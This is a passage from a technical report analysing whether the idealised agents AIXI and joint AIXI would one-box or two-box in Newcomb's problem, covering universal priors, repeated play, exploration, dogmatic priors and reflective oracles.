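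The threshold rises by one bit each time C's probability of one-boxing halves. At $2^{-40}$ instead of $2^{-20}$, it is about 29 bits. The effect can also favour one-boxing. If the agent's choice is random under C and the always-empty program gives one-boxing a probability of $2^{-20}$, the agent still one-boxes even when C is almost 29 bits behind. Neither shift depends on the Predictor's record.

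Repeated play favors C over D in particular. Suppose the agent starts with even odds between them and considers only the reward of the current round. Each time it two-boxes and finds the opaque box empty, the weight of D relative to C halves, because D assigned that action a probability of only one half. After ten such rounds C is 10 bits ahead, and in the eleventh the agent takes one box. AIXI could never switch in this way, because it doesn't treat its own actions as evidence for or against any program.

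An always-empty program doesn't lose weight relative to C in this way if it also gives one-boxing a probability of $2^{-20}$. Both programs then predict a history of two-boxing equally well, and considering one-boxing reduces both their weights by the same factor. Only their original odds matter, so C can be up to 9.96 bits behind, the same limit as for AIXI's matching programs. The joint prior therefore doesn't remove the need to compare program lengths, although its version of C can use a common cause and may well be shorter than an action-reading program.

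### What the joint prior learns from repeated rounds

The case for one-boxing would be stronger if long experience with the Predictor were certain to teach joint AIXI the connection between its choice and the box's content. Wyeth and Hutter test this in a very simple environment, where the agent outputs a bit and receives the same bit as its reward. If an action of 1 means "one box" and a reward of 1 means "full", this is an endless series of Newcomb rounds with an infallible Predictor, but without the $1,000.

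Wyeth and Hutter adapt a result on sequence prediction by Lattimore, Hutter and Gavane (2011) to show that the joint prior can fail to learn even that the correct reply copies the action. For some infinite sequence of actions, the probability that the joint prior's environment model gives to the correct reply doesn't converge to 1, so the probability it gives to the whole series of correct replies falls to zero. AIXI's prior can't fail in this way, because the short program that copies the action keeps a fixed share of the prior weight. So joint AIXI's environment model doesn't always give the percepts at least a constant fraction of the probability that AIXI's prior gives them. Wyeth and Hutter conjecture that the same is true with the two swapped.

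The failure is less serious than it sounds. A model that gave every reply a probability of 0.99 would still be an excellent guide to Newcomb's problem, even though it would give a series of 1,000 replies a probability of only about 0.00004.

A second theorem clarifies what goes wrong. Like AIXI's prior, the joint prior can give the possible next symbols a total probability below 1, but one can rescale the probabilities to sum to 1. Wyeth and Hutter prove that in every deterministic environment they consider, the rescaled prior's probability for the correct next percept converges to 1, whatever actions the agent takes, as long as the interaction never ends.

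The two theorems apply to the same sequences in the copying environment, so the unscaled prior's failure can't come from continuing to predict the wrong bit. The wrong bit's probability becomes negligible compared with the right one's, and the remaining probability is that no further percept arrives. If joint AIXI assigns that outcome a value of zero, a missing probability of 10% after one-boxing reduces the value of one-boxing from $1,000,000 to $900,000 in a final round, which doesn't change the choice. The missing probability would have to exceed about 99.9% to change it, and the theorem leaves open whether the gap is that large.

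For repeated Newcomb games, the positive theorem covers a Predictor that is infallible or errs by a computable rule, such as in every hundredth round, but not one that errs at random in 1% of rounds. Wyeth and Hutter think the result is unlikely to extend to random environments, but they leave the question open. The theorem also applies only to percepts that follow actions the agent takes. An agent that two-boxes forever will learn to expect an empty box after two-boxing, but the theorem gives no guarantee about what it will expect from one-boxing.

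All these results let an adversary choose the actions. Wyeth and Hutter do this because joint AIXI, like AIXI, is harder to compute than any of its hypotheses, so none of them generates its behaviour, which is hard to analyse. The sequences that cause trouble must be uncomputable. Joint AIXI's choices may be uncomputable too, so this doesn't rule out such a sequence, but it might never produce one. Nobody has proved whether joint AIXI learns to act well in reasonable environments, or shown that it ends up one-boxing against a reliable Predictor.

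### Two probability models for one problem

AIXI and joint AIXI can have the same experience and still disagree, because they put the action in different places in their probability models. Wolpert and Benford (2010), in *What does Newcomb’s paradox teach us?*, trace the human disagreement to a similar difference. They write $y$ for the choice and $g$ for the forecast, and give the two camps the names Fearful and Realist. Any joint distribution over the two variables can be split in two ways:

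$$P(y,g)=P(g\mid y)\,P(y)\quad\text{(Fearful)},\qquad P(y,g)=P(y\mid g)\,P(g)\quad\text{(Realist)}.$$

Fearful thinks the Predictor controls $P(g\mid y)$, the accuracy of its forecast $g$, and the player controls $P(y)$, the distribution over its choice $y$. If the Predictor is accurate, the player should then one-box with probability 1. Realist thinks the Predictor controls $P(g)$ and the player controls $P(y\mid g)$. Since the player doesn't know the forecast, it has to choose the same way whatever $g$ is, and two-boxing is best for any $P(g)$.

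Fearful and Realist each reason correctly within one game, but Wolpert and Benford prove that nobody can play both games at once. Suppose the Predictor is right 90% of the time about either choice, as Fearful assumes, and the player two-boxes with probability ¾. Then the probability of two-boxing is about 96% when the Predictor has forecast two-boxing and 25% when it has forecast one-boxing. Realist assumes the player is free to make these two probabilities equal. For any accuracy above one half, they can be equal only if the player is certain to one-box or certain to two-box.

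The clash therefore doesn't depend on perfect prediction, and Wolpert and Benford call the Predictor's accuracy irrelevant to the paradox. Accuracy still matters within Fearful's game, where two-boxing is better if the Predictor does no better than chance. Their analysis doesn't use time or causes either, so it would be the same if the Predictor made its "forecast" after watching the choice. They conclude that Newcomb's question is "not properly posed" until someone specifies the game, and that it then has a unique answer.

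This diagnosis fits the disagreement about AIXI quite well. A matching program describes Fearful's game, and a fixed-content program describes Realist's. AIXI averages over both, so it doesn't have to choose between them. Joint AIXI always uses $P(g\mid y)$, as Fearful does, but under its prior that probability may hardly depend on $y$. The diagnosis explains why the two sides didn't address each other's arguments, but it doesn't settle which game a universal prior favours, since that depends on program lengths.

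*A causal modeling perspective on decision theory* (Sjölander, 2026) specifies a model and uses it to compare decision theories instead of actions. The model's equations describe a population of agents. An agent's decision theory influences both its action and the forecast, for instance because the Predictor can read the agent's body language or neural activity. The action doesn't influence the forecast, since it comes later. Sjölander then imagines a policy-maker who could make everyone follow one decision theory, and asks which theory would earn agents the most on average.

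He assumes that the agents' beliefs are accurate and that the Predictor is good enough for evidential agents to one-box. Causal agents two-box, as do followers of his own "personal decision theory", under which agents maximise what they themselves would get instead of a population average. Let $\Delta$ be the probability that the Predictor forecasts two-boxing if everyone follows causal decision theory, minus the same probability if everyone follows evidential decision theory. Causal decision theory earns more when

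$$\Delta<\frac{K}{M},$$

which is 0.001 at the usual payoffs. If the decision theory fully determines the forecast, $\Delta=1$, and evidential agents get $1,000,000 while causal agents get $1,000. If the Predictor looks only at things like age and education, it can't react when the policy-maker changes how people decide, so $\Delta=0$. Should it then forecast two-boxing for 70% of people, evidential agents average $300,000 and causal agents $301,000.

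An evidential agent applies the same threshold to a different quantity, which is how much more often the Predictor forecasts two-boxing for people who two-box than for people who one-box. A Predictor that relies on age and education can exceed the threshold in the existing population even if $\Delta=0$. Evidential agents would then one-box because of a correlation that switching to evidential decision theory doesn't preserve.

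Sjölander also considers agents that randomise. If the forecast probability of two-boxing rises slowly at first as agents two-box more often, an agent can earn more by occasionally two-boxing than by always one-boxing. For example, if the forecast probability is $p^2$ for an agent that two-boxes with probability $p$, the best choice at the usual payoffs is $p=0.0005$, which earns 25 cents more on average than always one-boxing.

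For someone designing an agent, $\Delta$ is the relevant quantity. Replacing AIXI's prior with the joint prior changes how the agent decides, and a Predictor that inspects the agent's code could react to that change. If the joint prior leads to one-boxing and the Predictor recognises this, the agent with the joint prior ends up richer. However, Sjölander's comparison assumes that the agent's beliefs are accurate, and with a universal prior their accuracy depends on what the agent has been able to observe.

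## What evidence can separate the rival models

AIXI can learn about the Predictor by hearing about the game, watching other people play, and playing it. It one-boxes in a final choice only if the evidence up to then leaves the matching programs less than about 10 bits behind the fixed-content ones. The bit counts below are this report's own calculations unless credited to someone else.

### A description of the game

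People usually learn about Newcomb's problem from a description in English, which AIXI would receive as one more percept. The description gives AIXI evidence about what is in the box only if the programs that still fit its observations connect what people say with what happens next. AIXI can learn that connection only from earlier statements it was able to check.

Suppose a speaker has correctly announced the results of 40 coin tosses in advance. A program that generates the announcements and the tosses separately needs 40 more bits than one that copies the tosses from the announcements, minus the length of the copying rule. If the same speaker now says that one-boxers find a million and two-boxers find an empty box, a matching program can reuse the rule, while a contrary program needs an exception to it. The speaker's description can therefore break the tie between matching and contrary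 programs. It is weaker evidence against the fixed-content programs, because the speaker also says that the Predictor filled or emptied the box yesterday, which is true in those programs.

One participant in the 2014 discussion thought a learning algorithm could not be expected to beat a coin toss on a problem it encounters only once. If AIXI had been trained on problems stated in English, he argued, its weight would have shifted to programs that take a description and an action and output a reward. Such a program could follow any computable decision theory. The theory AIXI ended up with would depend on its history and on the bias of its universal machine, and he expected it to be some rough approximation that had worked well so far.

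Two invented training histories illustrate his point. In the first, every problem has the form "the left button pays 5, the right button pays 3". The shortest rule that fits is that an action pays the amount the description links to it, and the description of Newcomb's problem links one-boxing to a million. In the second, many problems mention misleading correlations, such as rain falling on days when people carry umbrellas, and AIXI has found that leaving its umbrella at home doesn't keep it dry. The shortest rule now distinguishes what an action causes from what is merely correlated with it, so AIXI may well take both boxes when given the same description of Newcomb's problem.

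His opponent replied that this confuses training an AIXI to answer written problems with putting an experienced AIXI in front of two boxes. The first participant granted the distinction but said that only an experiment, which is physically impossible to run, could show which decision theory the experienced AIXI would resemble. That seems too pessimistic, since AIXI's choice follows from its weights, which we can reason about. But he was right that the description doesn't determine those weights.

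### Watching other players

The main defender of two-boxing proposed a more concrete way to inform AIXI. The Predictor sets up AIXI's two boxes in plain view, then plays with 1,000 other agents while AIXI watches. In each game, AIXI sees whether the money goes into the box, hears the rules explained, and watches the player choose and open the box. The Predictor forecasts correctly in all 1,000 games, or in 999 if one prefers, and nobody touches AIXI's own boxes in the meantime.

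His opponent calculated how many bits the link saves over 1,000 games. If about half the players take one box, in no recognisable pattern, a program that generates the box contents and the choices separately needs 2,000 bits for them, while one that generates a single list and copies it needs 1,000. The unlinked program's weight is therefore lower by a factor of up to $2^{1000}$, and both sides agreed that AIXI would drop it. The saving is smaller when the players are more alike: about 469 bits if a tenth of them one-box, 81 bits if a hundredth do, and next to nothing if they all take two boxes. One wrong forecast adds about 10 bits to the linked program, to specify which game it was.

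However, a program can link the content to the player in two ways. It can set the content equal to the player's choice, or to what the Predictor can infer about the player. Both rules give the same contents for the 1,000 other players, so further games between the Predictor and other people don't change the odds between the rules. When AIXI plays, its choice comes from the action tape but the Predictor's evidence doesn't, so the choice rule becomes a matching program and the inference rule becomes a fixed-content program.

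Watching players can still matter, because it rules out programs with no link between a player's choice and the box's contents. Suppose the inference rule takes 52 bits to write, the choice rule takes 60, and half the players one-box in no recognisable order.

| Games watched | Share of the choice rule | Expected gain from it | AIXI's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $2^{-60}$ | Practically nothing | Two boxes |
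| 40 | About 1 in a million | $0.95 | Two boxes |
| 51 | 1/769 | $1,300 | One box |
| 1,000 | 1/257 | $3,891 | One box |

AIXI switches from two-boxing to one-boxing after the first 51 games, and the other 949 add little. If the choice rule were 15 bits longer than the inference rule, instead of 8, the choice rule's expected gain would level off at about $31, and AIXI would two-box after any number of games.

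Observing the Predictor's record weakens the contrary programs, because they must then describe a Predictor that is right about 1,000 players and systematically wrong about one. A rule with that exception takes a longer program to state than a rule without it. The two sides had already argued about how much longer, and the answer depends on whether the surviving programs describe people and boxes or particles.

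The defender of two-boxing thought the games would teach AIXI more than this. AIXI sees the same players as the Predictor, so it should find whatever reveals their choices and learn to forecast them equally well. He took this to show that AIXI would explain forecasts and choices by a common cause, and would then expect the content of its own box to depend on facts already available. But if a player's manner reveals the choice, both rules can use it to save the same number of bits. One computes the content from the manner, while the other computes the choice from the manner and then copies it.

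His opponent doubted that the record would carry over to AIXI. Watching software predict simple programs whose code he could read wouldn't convince him that it could predict *him*, and he thought he was more like those programs than AIXI is like any agent it can predict. If some of AIXI's surviving programs treat AIXI as a special case, with the Predictor merely guessing when AIXI plays, they take some of the weight and leave less for programs in which the prediction matches AIXI's choice.

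A flawless record is also evidence about the Predictor's method. A method that is right 99% of the time has only about 1 chance in 23,000 of getting 1,000 forecasts in a row right, so such a record favours a perfect method over it by 14.5 bits. The record hardly counts against a method that is right 99.9% of the time, which would produce it 37% of the time. If Neal is right that near-perfect prediction requires simulating the player's thoughts, 1,000 correct forecasts are good evidence of simulation. But a simulation that finishes before the player acts is another form of inference, so this evidence doesn't favour the choice rule.

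### The agent's own choices as evidence

Only games that AIXI itself plays can separate the two rules, because the rules agree about all others. Suppose AIXI has played $n$ rounds and the content has matched its action every time. A matching program copies each content from the action tape, so it needs no extra bits to encode the contents. A fixed-content program can't read the current action, so it has to predict AIXI's choice in each round to get the content right.

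Let $D_n$ be the number of bits this takes, given everything else on record, including AIXI's earlier actions. If the matching programs started $d$ bits behind, they are now about $d-D_n$ bits behind. The evidence for them is therefore roughly the description length of AIXI's own choice sequence. If the next round is the last, AIXI one-boxes when

$$d-D_n<9.96.$$

The participant who proposed reading the tape had the same idea in 2014, though without the formula. He said that repeated correct forecasts could favour a program that reads the tape, because it needn't duplicate the data already on the tape.

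With a penalty of 100 bits, the evidence has to supply a little over 90.

| AIXI's past choices | Evidence per round | Rounds before it one-boxes |
|---|---|---|
| Half one-boxing, no pattern | 1 bit | 91 |
| A tenth one-boxing, no pattern | 0.47 bits | 192 |
| A hundredth one-boxing, no pattern | 0.08 bits | 1,115 |
| One-boxing in every second round | None after the first few rounds | Never |
| Always two-boxing | None after the first few rounds | Never |

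In the first row, each round halves the weight of the fixed-content programs, because half of them specified the wrong content for that round. After 90 rounds the penalty is down to 10 bits, and AIXI still two-boxes, by a margin of $24 in expected payoff. It switches to one-boxing one round later. In the last two rows, a few bits of code ("always empty", or "full in odd rounds") predict the box's content in every round, so the matching programs never catch up in weight.

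An imperfect Predictor slows this down. If the choices have no pattern and the Predictor is 99% accurate, each round yields about 0.92 bits and AIXI needs about 98 rounds. It needs about 480 rounds at 75% accuracy and roughly 330,000 at 51%, because each round then provides almost no evidence.

To explain why AIXI's choices might vary, the tape-reading participant imagined an AIXI that lives in a house and plays Newcomb's problem many times. Sometimes it wants a lot of money and sometimes it doesn't, because cash in the house attracts burglars or might get it jailed for money laundering. Since AIXI seeks only reward, it would turn down money only when having it would lower its later rewards. Suppose it is convinced that the opaque box is always empty. On an ordinary day it takes both boxes for the $1,000. On a day when it expects burglars, it takes only the opaque box to avoid getting any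 money, and finds a million dollars in it.

His opponent objected that this isn't Newcomb's problem, because the agent has to prefer the million and playing repeatedly is a different game from playing once. Both points are correct, but earlier rounds that aren't Newcomb's problem can still be evidence about a later round that is.

A better objection is that the definition of $D_n$ lets a fixed-content program use everything else on record. If AIXI fears burglars because it has read about them in the newspaper, such a program can model the Predictor as reading the newspaper too and filling the box on days with burglary reports. If this rule takes 30 bits to write, the program predicts the contents from then on, and the evidence for the matching programs stops growing at about 30 bits, which isn't enough to overcome a 100-bit penalty. The house helps only if AIXI's choices depend on its past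 in some way that no short program captures. They might, since no program can compute AIXI's choices in general, but nobody has shown that everyday life in a house would make them do so.

Choosing by dice roll would remove the pattern. But the Predictor would then have to foresee the dice, and in many versions of the problem it leaves the box empty for anyone it expects to choose at random. In those versions, the agent would find the box empty when it one-boxed, which would be evidence against the matching programs.

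### The trap and the value of an experiment

Another participant claimed that AIXI would quickly learn to one-box if it met the problem repeatedly. AIXI would only have to set a bit and observe the reward, which a toy learning program can do. But this requires AIXI to try both settings of the bit.

Suppose AIXI two-boxes in the first round and finds the opaque box empty. This rules out the always-full programs and the contrary programs. The always-empty and matching programs both predicted an empty box, so their relative odds don't change. If the always-empty programs are more than 10 bits ahead and AIXI considers only the current round's reward, it two-boxes again and finds the opaque box empty again, as the always-empty programs predicted. After a million rounds, AIXI has a billion dollars instead of a trillion, even though every prediction it made about the outcomes of its own choices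 was right.

Leike and Hutter (2015) describe the general limitation in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*. As AIXI acts, its estimate of the value of its own policy converges to the true value, but this guarantee doesn't cover actions it never takes. In the trap, AIXI correctly expects $1,000 from two-boxing and wrongly expects almost nothing from one-boxing. Because it never one-boxes, it never corrects the second estimate.

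However, AIXI plans over its whole lifetime, so it considers how it could use the result of an experiment. Suppose $m$ rounds remain, including this one, and the matching programs have share $a$ while the always-empty programs have the rest. AIXI can two-box throughout, or it can one-box now, keep doing so if the box is full, and go back to two-boxing if it is empty.

| | Matching programs true | Always-empty programs true |
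|---|---|---|
| Two-box throughout | $Km$ | $Km$ |
| One-box once, then follow the result | $Mm$ | $K(m-1)$ |

The experiment gains $(M-K)m$ in the first case and loses $K$ in the second, so it is worth making when

$$a(M-K)m>(1-a)K,\qquad\text{or roughly}\qquad a>\frac{K}{Mm}.$$

In bits, the penalty has to be below $\log_2(999m)$.

| Rounds remaining | Tolerated penalty |
|---|---|
| 1 | 9.96 bits |
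| 100 | 16.6 bits |
| 1,000 | 19.9 bits |
| 1,000,000 | 29.9 bits |
| 1,000,000,000 | 39.9 bits |

With a million rounds to go and a penalty of 29 bits, AIXI assigns a probability of about one in 540 million to its action determining what is in the box. The expected gain from the experiment is about $1,860 and the cost is $1,000, so AIXI takes one box. At 30 bits the expected gain is $930, so it takes both. AIXI would need more than $10^{27}$ rounds to overcome a penalty of 100 bits.

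If the only rival models are the always-empty and matching programs, an AIXI that declines to try one-boxing once will keep declining, because two-boxing leaves the odds between the models unchanged while the number of remaining rounds falls. AIXI therefore tries one-boxing early or never. This corrects a 2014 concession from the two-boxing side that AIXI should eventually try one-boxing, though it might take a very long time. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) makes the general point that AIXI explores only where it expects exploring to be useful. AIXI has no bonus for novelty, and it stops exploring once it is certain enough about its environment.

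One full box isn't quite decisive, although the calculation treats it that way. AIXI's prior also includes programs in which the box is empty in every round except the one where AIXI happened to experiment. Picking that round out of a million takes about 20 bits, so if the matching programs are 29 bits behind the always-empty ones, they start 9 bits behind these coincidence programs. After finding a full box, AIXI would still think it was probably a coincidence, but the matching programs would have about 1/513 of the probability, which is enough for it to one-box again. A few more tests would settle the matter. They cost a few thousand dollars at most, and AIXI pays for them only if the first box is full, so they hardly change the threshold.

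Discounting matters more. If AIXI values each round's reward at a fraction $\gamma$ of the previous round's, $1/(1-\gamma)$ replaces $m$ in the formula. With $\gamma=0.99$, an agent that will live forever experiments only as readily as one that doesn't discount and has 100 rounds left, and the tolerated penalty is 16.6 bits.

Someone in 2014 also suggested letting the agent practise with play money. Critics replied that an agent playing for nothing doesn't prefer the million, and that practice gives it a chance to commit itself to one-boxing. With play money, AIXI would lose no real money by experimenting. One-boxing in the practice round would then be worthwhile if a real round follows, the Predictor also forecasts the practice round, and the always-empty programs are the only rivals to the matching programs. Any positive weight on the matching programs would be enough.

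### Dogmatic priors and the choice of machine

An always-empty program threatens a one-boxer with the loss of $1,000, once. Programs can threaten much worse. Leike and Hutter construct what they call a dogmatic prior, which can hold AIXI to any computable policy someone cares to pick. The construction starts from an ordinary universal prior $\xi$ and adds an environment $\nu$ that imitates $\xi$ exactly as long as the agent follows the chosen policy. After the first deviation, $\nu$ pays a reward of zero forever. The new prior is

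$$\xi'=\tfrac12\,\nu+\tfrac{\varepsilon}{2}\,\xi,$$

where $\varepsilon$ is a small number. It is still universal, because every computable environment keeps some weight.

While AIXI follows the policy, $\nu$ and $\xi$ predict the same percepts, so no observation can change their relative weights, and AIXI's belief in $\nu$ stays at $1/(1+\varepsilon)$. With rewards scaled to lie between 0 and 1, deviating can be worth at most $\varepsilon/(1+\varepsilon)$, even if $\xi$ predicts the maximum reward for it. AIXI therefore conforms as long as it expects more than $\varepsilon$ from conforming.

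In Newcomb's problem, a mildly dogmatic prior is enough to keep AIXI two-boxing. With "always two-box" as the policy and $\varepsilon=1/1024$, one-boxing is worth at most $1,001,000/1,025, or about $977 a round, because the largest reward in a round is $1,001,000. Two-boxing pays at least $1,000 a round, so AIXI always two-boxes. A longer lifetime doesn't help here, because under $\nu$ an experiment costs $1,000 in every remaining round, and the possible loss grows as fast as the possible gain. Under the always-empty programs, an experiment costs only $1,000 in total.

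A designer could equally well choose the policy "always one-box", and AIXI would then collect a million dollars a round from a reliable Predictor. Leike and Hutter prove that for any policy and any finite lifetime, some universal prior makes that policy the only optimal one for as long as the agent follows it. So versions of AIXI that one-box and versions that two-box both satisfy Hutter's definition.

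"Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality" constructs an indifference prior for an agent with a lifetime of $m$ binary choices. The prior's universal machine treats the first $m$ bits of every program as a mask, flips the agent's actions wherever the mask has a 1, and runs the rest of the program on the result. Because every mask is equally likely, the agent's actions make no difference to what it expects. In Newcomb's problem it would be indifferent even to the $1,000 it can see, and its choice would depend on how it breaks ties.

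Leike and Hutter call these machines unnatural. A common suggestion for excluding them is to require that an acceptable machine and some reference machine can each imitate the other with a short compiler, which is code placed in front of the other machine's programs. By Leike and Hutter's formula, the dogmatic machine with $\varepsilon=1/1024$ can imitate the reference machine with a 10-bit compiler. In the other direction, the compiler has to describe the reference machine, the policy and $\varepsilon$, and the last two are very simple here. A limit on compiler length might therefore fail to exclude this machine. The requirement also doesn't specify which machine should be the reference. Leike and Hutter report that an earlier attempt to find a natural machine, by averaging over how easily machines imitate one another, failed because the required average doesn't exist.

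If changing the universal machine adds 100 bits to the shortest program for the true environment, Solomonoff's bound on prediction errors rises by about 35, which is small over a million predictions. No comparable theorem limits the effect on AIXI's actions, and a compiler between two ordinary machines can easily be longer than the 10-bit margin of a final choice.

*Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) connects the failure of agents like AIXI to learn optimal behaviour with environments in which one wrong action can cause a permanent loss. Repeated Newcomb games don't carry that risk, since a player who tries one box can go back to two in the next round. The dogmatic AIXI keeps making the same choice because it wrongly expects a permanent loss if it switches.

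Adding exploration to AIXI can help. Meulemans and colleagues mention Thompson sampling, in which the agent draws one hypothesis at random according to its weight and acts on it for a while. Under the dogmatic prior above, such an agent draws something other than $\nu$ about once in 1,025 draws, so it eventually tries one-boxing. With a 30-bit penalty on the matching programs, this would take about a billion draws. Leike and Hutter discuss BayesExp, an agent whose average performance approaches the optimum whichever universal machine it uses. However, BayesExp has to explore a great deal, including by taking actions that it considers very likely to be harmful or dangerous.

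### When exploration teaches two-boxing

Another problem with random exploration in Newcomb's game is that the Predictor may foresee how often the agent explores but not when. Bell, Linsefors and colleagues (2021) study environments of this kind in *Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments*. In what they call a Newcomblike decision process, the reward and the next state may depend directly on the agent's policy, meaning the probabilities with which it chooses its actions, as well as on the current state and action, as in an ordinary decision process.

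Their version of Newcomb's problem uses small payoffs. If the agent one-boxes with probability $p$, the opaque box is full with probability $p$ and then holds 10, and the clear box always holds 5. For any given policy, one-boxing is worth $10p$ on average and two-boxing is worth $10p+5$. The policy as a whole earns

$$p\cdot 10p+(1-p)(10p+5)=5+5p,$$

so the best policy is to one-box every time, although two-boxing is the better action under every policy.

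Bell and colleagues study learners that keep a running estimate of what each action pays and increasingly choose the action with the highest estimate. They call a policy strongly ratifiable if every action it takes is a best action given that policy. They prove that if such a learner settles on a policy and its estimates become accurate, the policy is strongly ratifiable in every state it keeps visiting. In their version of Newcomb's problem, the only strongly ratifiable policy is to always two-box.

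If the learner's estimates become accurate only for actions it keeps taking, its policy has to meet only the weaker condition that the actions it takes all pay the same. A policy that always takes the same action meets this condition trivially. A learner that stops exploring early enough can settle on one-boxing because it no longer checks what two-boxing would pay.

With the usual payoffs and a learner that tries the other action in 1% of rounds, the averages come out as follows.

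| Learner's usual choice | What the Predictor foresees | Average from one-boxing | Average from two-boxing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two boxes | Each action | $1,000,000 | $1,000 |
| Two boxes | Only the probabilities | $10,000 | $11,000 |
| One box | Only the probabilities | $990,000 | $991,000 |

In the first row, a single exploratory round shows the learner that one-boxing pays more, so the claim about toy learning programs is right for that Predictor. Bell and colleagues note that in most versions of the problem, the Predictor predicts the action itself and the problem reduces to an ordinary decision process. They consider their own version more realistic for AI systems, because an AI can act pseudo-randomly while someone who knows its source code can work out the probabilities of its actions. Against a Predictor that works from those probabilities, exploration supports two-boxing, even for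 a learner that currently one-boxes and earns about $990,000 a round.

They give a similar example with self-driving cars. A company lets its cars drive carefully on some days and aggressively on others, chosen at random, and finds that careful driving works better. Other drivers don't know which kind of day it is, so they behave the same way on both. Once other drivers know that the company's cars are always careful, they cut in front of them, and the benefit shrinks.

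Some learners never settle on a policy. In the problem called Death in Damascus, Death goes to whichever of two cities it expects the agent to be in, and the only strongly ratifiable policy is to choose each city with equal probability. A learner that always favours one action, apart from rare exploration, can't settle on that policy. In Newcomb's problem, another theorem rules out switching forever in fixed proportions. If the frequencies of such a learner's actions converge, the actions that keep a positive share must be equally good when the learner takes each of them all the time. Always one-boxing yields 10 and always two-boxing yields 5, so they can't both keep a positive share.

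These theorems don't cover AIXI, which has models of its environment instead of a running estimate for each action. Bell and colleagues leave learners with models to future work. AIXI also doesn't randomise, so a Predictor that can work out its policy knows what it will do in each round. If AIXI planned to try one-boxing as an experiment, the Predictor would foresee this and fill the box, and AIXI would correctly learn that the box is full when it one-boxes. If a designer adds random exploration to get AIXI out of the trap, and the Predictor can foresee only the probabilities, the contents no longer depend on the action. AIXI would then learn, correctly, that two-boxing pays $1,000 more in every round.

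Bell and colleagues mention earlier work on learners that assign values to whole policies instead of single actions, and these learners converge to the policy with the highest average reward among those they consider. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* also evaluates policies. Its agent plays for $10 and $1 against a Predictor that reads its policy, and it one-boxes once the Predictor's accuracy exceeds 55%. But the programmers gave the agent the payoffs and the accuracy in advance, so the result doesn't show whether an agent could discover the link between its policy and the prediction.

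The agent in the same paper judges uncertain hypotheses by the worst case instead of by an average, and one experiment measures how much reward this caution loses. The agent chooses between two slot machines, and the one that pays more often may also carry a small risk of losing 1,000. When 99% of the worlds had this risk, a Bayesian agent that wrongly thought such worlds were rare had a median regret (the expected reward it gave up by not playing optimally) of about 610, against about 10 for the cautious agent. When 99% of the worlds were safe, the cautious agent's median regret was about 40, against 0.4 for a Bayesian agent with the right prior. In repeated Newcomb games, an agent that judged the always-empty and matching models by the worst case would never leave the trap. It would take both boxes however many rounds remained, because the worst result of trying one box is an empty box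 and a loss of $1,000.

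## Whether the agent can represent a perfect predictor of itself

The calculations so far assume that a reliable Predictor of AIXI could exist. Some participants in the 2014 discussion doubted this, and thought that asking whether AIXI takes one box or two might not make sense. AIXI is incomputable, and no environment program can compute its choices in general. They said that if even a rough guess at AIXI's behaviour takes infinite computing power, arguing about its choice is a waste of time.

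AIXI might be able to outguess any Predictor that runs on an ordinary computer. It can have an exact model of such a Predictor, simulate it and find out what it forecast. Newcomb's problem normally assumes that the agent can't foresee the Predictor's mistakes, and this assumption may fail when the Predictor is computable and the agent isn't.

AIXI could exploit such a model in Matching Pennies, a game in which two players each show heads or tails and one of them wins if the coins differ. If AIXI is that player and has learned its opponent's program, it works out its opponent's next move and shows the other side. So no computable forecaster can be right about AIXI in every situation.

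Newcomb's problem gives AIXI no reason to contradict the forecast. A correct forecast always exists, and the Predictor only has to know whether $a-b$ is above or below 0.001. It can't always determine this, because some short programs run for a very long time before they print anything, and no algorithm can tell in general whether a given program will ever reproduce AIXI's history.

The payoffs can make the prediction easy, though. One participant suggested putting $999,999 in the clear box and offering the game to people who are short of money. Nearly all of them would take both boxes, so a Predictor that always left the opaque box empty would nearly always be right. In this version, AIXI would take one box only if $a-b$ exceeded 0.999999, so the matching programs would have to outweigh everything else by about a million to one.

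### A predictor that runs out of time

Another participant described a Predictor that takes the agent's source code, simulates it for a long but finite time, and fills the opaque box only if the simulation definitely one-boxes. No agent gets $1,001,000 from this Predictor, though some get nothing.

1. The Predictor starts simulating AIXI.
2. AIXI is simulating the Predictor, so the simulation has to include a simulated Predictor, which is simulating AIXI in turn, and so on without end.
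3. The Predictor runs out of time before the simulation reaches a decision, and leaves the box empty.
4. AIXI has no time limit. It sees that the Predictor will run out of time, concludes that the box is empty, and takes both boxes for $1,000.

The same thing happens to any agent that runs the Predictor's program to the end before deciding. If the Predictor stops after a billion steps, the agent needs more than a billion steps to decide, so the Predictor stops before the agent reaches a decision. An agent whose whole program is "take one box" finishes in a few steps and gets the million.

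The time limit makes this Predictor computable, so AIXI can represent it perfectly. A program that contains the Predictor is an always-empty program. The Predictor is right about AIXI only because running out of time leaves the box empty, as a prediction of two-boxing would. If matching programs had enough weight to make AIXI one-box, the Predictor would still run out of time, and AIXI would get nothing.

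The participant who proposed this example said one could see AIXI as penalised for being too smart. But he thought an even smarter agent would add a line to its own source code telling it to one-box in situations like this. AIXI can't consider doing so, because its actions are, by definition, its only outputs.

His opponent replied that a better Predictor would look for a proof of what AIXI will do, like the four-step argument for two-boxing, instead of simulating it. This answers the claim that nobody can foresee an incomputable agent's choice, but it doesn't give AIXI a model of itself, and the two-boxing side blamed AIXI's loss of the million on that missing model. Researchers have since constructed agents with such a model, so we can check whether it changes the choice.

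### Reflective oracles

In computer science, an oracle is a hypothetical device that answers questions for a program, including questions that no program could answer alone. A halting oracle, for example, can determine whether a program will ever finish, but only if that program has no oracle itself. It wouldn't help two agents predict each other, because each agent would be a program with an oracle.

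*Reflective Oracles* (Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano, 2015) uses an oracle that answers questions about programs that consult the same oracle. Each question is whether a given program prints 1 with probability greater than a given number $p$. The oracle answers yes if the probability is higher than $p$ and no if it is lower. If the two are equal, it may give either answer and may choose at random.

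Letting the oracle randomise prevents paradoxes. Suppose a program queries the oracle about whether the program is more likely to print 1 than 0, then prints 0 if the answer is yes and 1 if it is no. If the oracle always answers yes, the program always prints 0, so the answer is wrong. Always answering no is also wrong, because the program then always prints 1. But if the oracle answers yes half the time, the program prints 1 with probability exactly ½, and either answer is allowed.

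Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein (2016) prove in *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* that some reflective oracle is limit-computable. Their algorithm starts with approximate answers to a few questions about programs and checks them by running those programs for a limited number of steps. It then adds more questions and makes the answers more precise. The resulting oracle can't serve as a halting oracle, because randomising removes too much information.

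An agent can use a reflective oracle to choose between two actions, 0 and 1. Let $u(0)$ and $u(1)$ be their expected rewards, scaled to lie between 0 and 1. Fallenstein and colleagues define a program $E$ that prints 1 with probability

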